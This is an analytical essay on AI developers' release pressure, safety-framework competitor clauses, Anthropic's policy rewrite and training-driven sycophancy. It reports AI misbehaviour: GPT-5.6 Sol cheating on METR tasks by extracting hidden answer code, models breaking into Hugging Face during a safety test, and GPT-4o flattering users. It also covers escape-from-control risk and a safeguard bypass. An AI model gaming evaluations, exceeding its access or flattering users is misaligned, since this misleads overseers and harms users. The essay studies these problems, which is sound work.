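By a rough calculation, automation would have to make testing about 26 times as fast for one week to match six months of the old testing. Suppose that a serious problem takes *T* days to find on average and is equally likely to turn up on any day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − exp(−*t*/*T*). If *T* is 60, testers have a 95% chance of finding the problem in six months, 22% in 15 days and 11% in a week. Automation that made the search ten times as fast would raise the one-week chance to 69%.

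Developers could check whether a testing window is long enough by recording when testers make each serious finding. If testers are still making important ones on the last day, the window is too short. GPT-4's testers needed two months, but that figure comes from one model, and testers in 2022 had less experience of what to look for. A developer could also give a second team the released model for two months, without showing it the first team's results, and see whether its conclusions differ. Counting the problems that users discover after launch is less informative, because hundreds of millions of people will find things that no test team would. Some of those problems, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, also have causes other than a lack of time.

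More time wouldn't fix every weakness in the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it had access to the final model, a version without safeguards and the model's written reasoning. It tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (plausible range 13 to 11,400) when it left them out. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A longer window would have helped only if METR had used it to build tests that were harder to cheat on.

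### Anthropic's case for testing less often

Anthropic's record suggests that testing more often can come at the expense of thorough testing. Its safety framework once required a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened this to six months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

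Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this change, since it meant fewer mandatory assessments and let models improve for twice as long between them. The explanation is still plausible, because a full assessment every three months leaves little time for anything else if the same people run the tests and develop new ones. Apart from how often assessments are required, releasing models too often can leave less time for each one. In February 2026, Mowshowitz put the time between Anthropic's releases at a month or two. At that pace, a company can give each model a long test only if it has enough staff to test several at once.

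Anthropic's current policy partly separates its most thorough analysis from the release schedule. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, rather than with each new model, and aims for a higher standard than in its system cards. These reports don't have to be finished in time for a launch, but people may use a model for months before one covers it. To limit this gap, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, though Anthropic decides which models qualify.

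### Who delayed releases in 2026

Companies can delay a release when someone with enough power insists. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partner organisations at the US government's request. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that officials approved each one. An executive order earlier that month had asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the norm because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It published a first system card with the preview and continued testing while access was limited. The card for the full launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is dated July 9, so the staged release seems to have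 added about two weeks.

The government had intervened more forcefully against Anthropic two weeks before the preview. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and on June 12 the government barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using it. Anthropic couldn't separate users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the order to a report that Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did, but it built a new system to detect and block such attempts before the model returned. Fixing the problem before launch would have disrupted customers less, though a longer test might not have found it.

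In August, OpenAI paused some internal work with an unreleased model, Astra, after tests showed so much progress over a few days that the company could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), limited the pause to internal work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. This counts in favour of frequent testing, since OpenAI detected the change and acted on it within days. But other work on Astra continued, and the announcement didn't mention any delay to the model's release.

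The Astra pause also applied at a stage that tests just before release can't cover. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, argued afterwards that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage before release. Earlier testing would also ease some of the deadline pressure, although testers would still have to check whether their results held for the final model.

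A month after the Astra announcement, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Anthropic did limit the release to selected US organisations, so fewer people were exposed to any problem the institute might have caught. The institute could still test the model if Anthropic allowed it, but only after those organisations had begun using it.

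## How safety policies come to depend on what rivals do

Capability thresholds should make it easier to resist pressure to launch on schedule, because the company decides in advance when a model needs stronger safeguards, rather than in the last week of testing. Anthropic (2026) called such rules "if-then" commitments when it announced the third version of its safety framework.

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of that time. The stricter ASL-3 required filters to block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready.

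The prospect of a pause gives every team in a company a reason to finish the safeguards on time. Anthropic credits its framework with getting many teams with other priorities to help build its filters against chemical and biological weapons. It turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The claim that the framework led to the filters is the company's own, but the filters exist, and some competitors have since built similar ones.

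Anthropic could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost, so ASL-3 never forced it to choose between its promise and its market position. A threshold that required a year's delay while rivals kept going would force that choice. Competitor clauses release a company from its own rules in roughly that situation.

### From emergencies to ordinary decisions

In October 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, compared these clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks took rivals' models into account, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The table also includes versions published since then.

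| Framework | What rivals do | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions, after consulting government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to act |
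| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others in the field don't adopt similar protocols | Make its own adoption depend on theirs |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards, under several conditions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Others lack strong safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | Follow its own plan instead of the stricter measures it recommends to the industry |
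| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards | Count this in favour of releasing its own |

The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no clause about what rivals do, and Anthropic's had one only for an "extreme emergency". Within about a year and a half, all three companies had made rivals' behaviour a factor in much less extreme decisions.

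OpenAI set the strictest terms for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. It must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The clause still drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. But OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause or meeting its conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group can rely on whatever public evidence exists about rivals' safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so outsiders may learn when this comparison was decisive.

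Google DeepMind removed its February 2025 sentence that September, but its policy still compares its models with rivals'. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a misuse risk as more acceptable if a similarly capable public model has few safeguards. It doesn't list that factor for judging safeguards against a model that escapes human control. With the same update, the company also began tracking some risks earlier and raised its security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

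Meta's February 2025 framework builds a comparison with other models into its risk threshold. A model counts as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could both stay below the threshold because the scenario could occur with either one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition.

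The wording also matters under laws such as California's SB 53, which require companies to follow their own frameworks. A company that lowers its safeguards under a clause it has published can argue that it is still complying. However, some companies now keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of the company's approach to specific regulations, and Anthropic has a similar document.

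### Does matching a careless rival add any risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic justified their clauses by appealing to marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. They argued that if a dangerous model is already available, strict safeguards on a second one do little to protect the world.

How much risk a model appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. A company can compare its model with a world without AI, with the models of an earlier year, with its own previous model or with a competitor's. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use fixed baselines for certain thresholds. Google DeepMind measures how much a model helps an attacker compared with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons refers to the best models of 2023. If the baseline is rivals' current models, it changes over time and gets worse whenever a rival's models become less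 safe.

To lower its safeguards without adding risk, a company has to establish that a rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would leave total risk about the same.

Companies find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model they mostly depend on published scores, which may come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. Safeguards are even harder to compare, because a developer may keep some of them secret, others don't show in the model's answers, and different techniques can give equal protection. If a company judged each of the three points correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only 51% of the time. It would probably also err toward seeing its rival as capable and careless,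 because a company under competitive pressure benefits from believing this.

Suppose the company gets the facts about its rival right. Whether total risk stays the same then depends on the kind of harm.

The claim is most plausible for deliberate misuse. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a second company whose model refuses to explain it may protect very few people. But this depends on attackers knowing about the downloadable model, being able to switch to it easily, and gaining nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely. An attacker may use the famous chatbot already on their phone, or may lack the hardware to run a downloaded model. Someone with access to both can use each for the steps it does best.

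A company that drops its safeguards because a rival has none adds to the harm from accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, because that harm grows with the number of users. Suppose that a model seriously harms 10 users per million each year without safeguards and 2 per million with them. A rival with 50 million users and no safeguards harms 500 people a year, while a company with 500 million users and safeguards harms 1,000. If the company drops its safeguards too, it harms 5,000, and the total rises from 1,500 to 5,500.

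Each poorly guarded model adds to the risk of losing control of AI. If one such model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second with the same independent chance raises the total to almost 2%, and six raise it to nearly 6%. Escaped models might also exchange code or make each other's behaviour more harmful, so the danger could be greater than the separate risks combined. Google DeepMind therefore has good reason to leave rivals' models out when it assesses its safeguards against this risk. However, it still allows comparisons with rivals when it judges whether its protection against theft is adequate, including for models that could speed up AI research.

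Courts have faced a similar argument before. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine, but some legal systems hold all five operators liable anyway.

### How small increases add up

A company could measure marginal risk perfectly and still contribute to a large increase in total risk. Suppose six firms lower their safeguards in turn, and each accepts a 10% rise in total risk as too small to matter. If each firm takes the level left by the previous one as its baseline, total risk ends up 77% higher (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77), although no firm approved an increase of more than 10%. Developers release models repeatedly, so they could all do this again, and after a second round total risk would be more than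 three times its original level.

Williams and colleagues compare this gradual increase to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. The increase can happen without any firm acting in bad faith. Safeguards could also decline faster if one careless firm leads several others to lower theirs at the same time.

A fixed baseline would prevent the gradual version. If the six firms agreed that the total could rise by no more than 10% from its starting point, each could add only about 1.6%. But someone would have to measure the total and divide up the allowance, which no single company can do for its rivals. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the firm it is responding to gives less protection. It keeps OpenAI from becoming the weakest, but OpenAI could still end up only slightly better, and the next firm could then point to two poorly guarded models.

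### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic completely rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals had weaker ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level of safeguards for future models and promises to go higher only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because it then has to keep only the safeguards it promised unconditionally, rather than the strong ones the old policy would have left in place.

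The largest commitment Anthropic dropped was to pause if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. It also stopped specifying safeguards more than one capability level ahead. Its old policy included a future requirement for security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic now only recommends this for the whole industry. It removed the threshold that would have required it to make a positive case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explaining why.

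Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or better whatever its rivals do. It also kept the executive responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

To make up for what it dropped, Anthropic added the risk reports described earlier and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. If Anthropic finds that the industry is imposing a high level of risk and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, the report must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and list what it did to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally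 approve a report. If this argument about marginal risk played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it too. In some cases outside experts must also review the reports.

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. In April it added that it might pause even when no rule required it to. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July 8, as current.

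In an appendix, Anthropic describes three situations in which it will respond to competitors by being more careful. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or which come with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
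- **All close competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt a significantly better safeguard at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay a model.

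None of these covers a close race in which one capable rival is careless, even though competitors have the most reason to cut corners in a close race. Anthropic would also be free to proceed if it couldn't find out what its rivals were doing, because a duty to delay applies only when it has clear or strong evidence, which it expects often to lack.

The promise to match careful competitors could still do some good. In the two-firm example, suppose one firm has credibly promised to copy the other and can see early enough what it is doing. The other firm then earns 49.4 by testing for three months and 47 by rushing, so it tests. But if the firm that made the promise finds out too late that its rival is rushing, the rival can take 80% of the market. In an industry with several developers, one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

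### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic defends the new policy mainly by arguing that one company can't make the world safe by pausing development. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the old requirements might also have been impossible for one company to meet alone. RAND considers the highest security level it defines, which would stop attacks by the most capable states, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

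Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. A company can lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can prove that it is dangerous. Karnofsky expects that if a company stopped at that point, others would see it as alarmist and some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. Anthropic has faced this uncertainty about the risk from biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies were finished.

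The weak point in this defence is the assumption that Anthropic is safer than whoever would replace it. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where all teams follow the same strategy, a team's withdrawal makes the race safer. With the values used earlier, going from five teams to four lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to 50%. A withdrawal can do harm only if the team that leaves is more careful than those that remain. This may be true of Anthropic, but every developer could believe it about itself, and then none would withdraw.

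The defence also covers only promises that could let a careless rival overtake Anthropic. It does not cover the commitments that Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic could have made: minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also proposes principles for legislation. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

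The pause is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never stop if its policy allowed it to continue. But Anthropic chose when to pause, and nothing in its policy prevents it from resuming at any time. A company that stops general release can also still let its staff use new models, which is how models speed up AI research. Nobody knows yet whether careless rivals will benefit. Changes in model quality have affected revenue within a few months, so the first half of 2027 should give some indication.

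### The temptation not to declare a threshold crossed

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made honest risk assessment harder. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to meet requirements it considered out of reach, or stop. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

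A simple calculation shows why the pressure is plausible. A company that cares only about its own interests will declare that a model has crossed the threshold if the cost of declaring is less than the damage it would suffer if it stayed silent and outsiders later established the crossing, multiplied by the chance that they do. Suppose that damage is $10 billion. If a declaration leads to a pause costing $8 billion, the company will declare only when the chance of exposure is above 80%. If it leads to reports and extra security work costing $500 million, any chance above 5% is enough. Unclear tests make silence safer for the company because outsiders can rarely prove that it was wrong.

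Events since the change fit this reasoning. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared in a share-sale filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. Anthropic made the declaration even though it had narrowed the definition in July to exclude AI tools that only kept progress from slowing.

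One declaration doesn't prove that the new policy caused it. Anthropic had another strong reason to be open, since companies that mislead investors in a share-sale filing can face legal penalties. The drawback of making a crossing easy to declare is that it no longer stops a company that isn't ready, as the old thresholds were supposed to. Under the current policy, crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to security research, fuller records of its AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and published reports, but not to a halt. The pause in general release 20 days later was a separate decision.

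It might be better if someone other than the developer decided whether a model has crossed a threshold. The consequences could then be serious without giving the people who judge the evidence a reason to ignore it. Anthropic itself writes that third-party governance of all frontier developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry recommendations.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics of the new policy argue that Anthropic made a promise, benefited from it and withdrew it when it became inconvenient. There is good evidence that Anthropic made the promise. It had called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its summary of the October 2024 version repeats the commitment, although that version also widened the competitor clause, which was in a footnote. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible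 for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

The footnote means that the promise was never absolute. But Anthropic didn't use the exception it had reserved, which would have required it to acknowledge the overall danger and press the government to act. Instead, it rewrote the policy, while stating that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused and others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". Karnofsky argues that changing the policy at the last moment would have sent a worse signal, because other companies would have learned that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. But they may have learned much the same thing when Anthropic dropped its commitment because it expected this to happen.

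Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options Anthropic had: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the footnote when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worry that Anthropic will now be more willing to deploy models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness, and that Anthropic largely evaluates itself. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had by early 2026.

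The case for openness is partly convincing, because a promise that a company will not keep gives customers and regulators false comfort. But the promise may still have influenced the company while it was in force. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build the ASL-3 safeguards. The new policy has to produce the same effort through goals that carry no penalty beyond embarrassment if missed.

One early result comes from Anthropic, which set itself the non-binding goal of building an automated system that could find ways around its filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people who discover such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. This suggests that a non-binding goal can get work done, but Anthropic had chosen a goal it was moderately confident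 of reaching and judged the result itself, so the result reveals little about what the company would do if a goal conflicted with a launch.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades developers' safety practices twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. They used public documents and news reports, along with a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains these results, with scores on a scale where an A is 4.0:

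| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another objected that every developer with a framework now excuses itself from applying it strictly when competitors don't apply theirs strictly.

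Successive versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks support the finding that rivals' conduct now matters more. "Weakened" describes the frameworks more accurately than "abandoned", because most of those METR reviewed in December 2025 still set conditions for halting a deployment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already introduced their clauses on rivals by then. It is harder to establish that one company's changes harm other companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update raised some of its standards two months after Anthropic's rewrite.

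The grades are expert opinions. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each factor counted within an area, so one could reward a detailed framework while another penalised it for being easy to change. This may be why Anthropic received both the best grade for its framework and some of the harshest criticism. The institute depends on what companies disclose and can't check most of it, which favours those that publish more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them.

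The institute also examined the companies' calls for restraint. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three wanted several well-resourced companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None had committed to stop first, and none had specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

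## How user approval becomes a training signal

Safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. A chatbot that praises its users' bad ideas doesn't cross any capability threshold, and a company can build one unintentionally. Developers train models on people's reactions to their answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that don't help them. This training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

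### From ratings to a changed model

A developer first trains a model on large amounts of text and then on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many requests, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually combines several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the criteria, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

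People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model to predict their ratings. This reward model learns from people's choices between two answers. It gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and in the usual design the predicted chance that someone prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices. Those choices record which answer someone liked on reading it, but not whether the advice turned out well. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, agreement raises the score even when the person is wrong.

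The company then runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to one randomly chosen group of users and another version to a second group, and compares what they do. If people rate the new model more highly and come back more often, the company has a good commercial reason to release it. It can then use their reactions in the next round of training.

Suppose a user asks about an angry email they want to send to their boss. An honest answer that advises waiting a day scores 0.9 on quality and 0.5 on approval. A flattering answer that calls the email brave scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval. If approval has weight *w* in the total score and quality has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer gets 0.9 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* is more than 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

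A developer can pass that point without noticing. If the score starts as 0.7 parts quality and 0.3 parts approval, the honest answer scores higher. It still does after the developer adds 0.15 parts of approval, which raises approval's share to 39%. A second addition of the same size raises the share to 46%, and the flattering answer then scores higher. If each addition were tested separately against the original score, both would look harmless because the honest answer would still score higher.

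Training can also turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. With equal weights, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, of strength *β*, for moving away from the original model. Training that balances the score and the penalty perfectly multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.05/*β*). If the original model flattered in 10% of such cases, the trained model will flatter in 23% when *β* is 0.05, and in 94% when *β* is 0.01.

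An A/B test is unlikely to catch the problem because it mostly measures approval again, and the flattering answer scores higher on approval, 0.9 to 0.5. The test would check the training only if the company also measured something that users' immediate reactions don't reveal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. The company published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a third, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

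OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them. This time it wanted to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The employees gave a simpler explanation, which was that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

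Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version known as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

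Some staff who tried the model by hand had doubts. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees recalled that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI described the warning more mildly, writing that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The two versions are hard to reconcile fully, though OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

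The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test to check that a new model met this governance requirement. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and the company hadn't yet brought its research on emotional reliance into the launch process. A sycophancy test was feasible, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

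Managers therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions. They chose the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

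In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, OpenAI described the restored version, a March update known as GG, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI could quickly remove the newest approval signal, but removing the sycophancy that had built up over several updates would have meant losing those improvements too.

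### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its first account, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, to let more people test models before release, and to offer several default personalities. In the second, on May 2, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality and other behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to put some models through an extra "alpha" phase with volunteers, to announce even subtle updates, and to explain their known limitations.

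GPT-5, which OpenAI made the default in August 2025, shows signs of progress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and more likely to push back on delusional thinking. That October, a team of Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o did but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. By the end of November, users could also choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

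The promises about OpenAI's own decisions are harder to check. Outsiders could confirm that behaviour can now block a launch only if they learned that OpenAI had held back a version users liked in an A/B test. OpenAI didn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction. When the company published figures on its users' mental health later that year, Georgetown Law (2025) objected that it hadn't described its method in detail or committed to regular updates, and had warned that future figures might not be comparable.

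Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. A company that judges a model by how often users return still has a commercial reason to respond to such complaints by making the model more flattering again.

### Do people's ratings reward flattery?

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the GPT-4o episode doesn't show the effect of user ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues (2024) had found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and a common explanation was that training on human ratings had made models agree with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tests that explanation on three collections of ratings. It starts from the premise that agreement isn't always sycophantic, because the user may be right.

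They used an AI model to grade how strongly each answer supported the user's view and whether that view deserved support. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which people preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection Anthropic built with crowdworkers. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used raters from five countries. In all three, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable.

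Raters often favoured agreement most clearly when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4 points, and the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. A developer can therefore reduce the pressure towards flattery by choosing different raters and asking them a different question.

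These findings weaken the simple account in which people want flattery and models learn to supply it, but user approval could still train models to agree too readily. If users are mostly right, raters have good reason to prefer answers that agree with them, and a model may learn from those ratings to agree with everyone. Training hard on a weak preference can also exaggerate it, as in the calculation above. And ChatGPT's feedback buttons resemble Chatbot Arena more than they resemble the other two collections, because people use them to rate answers to their own questions.

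Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that flattery can also arise without human ratings, when developers have an AI model score answers against written criteria, as they sometimes do. The researchers selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised such a value than when they played it down. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

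The largest effect, which required no training, came from placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The result fits OpenAI's observation that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. Cleaning up the ratings would not remove this source of flattery.

### Models trained to win an audience

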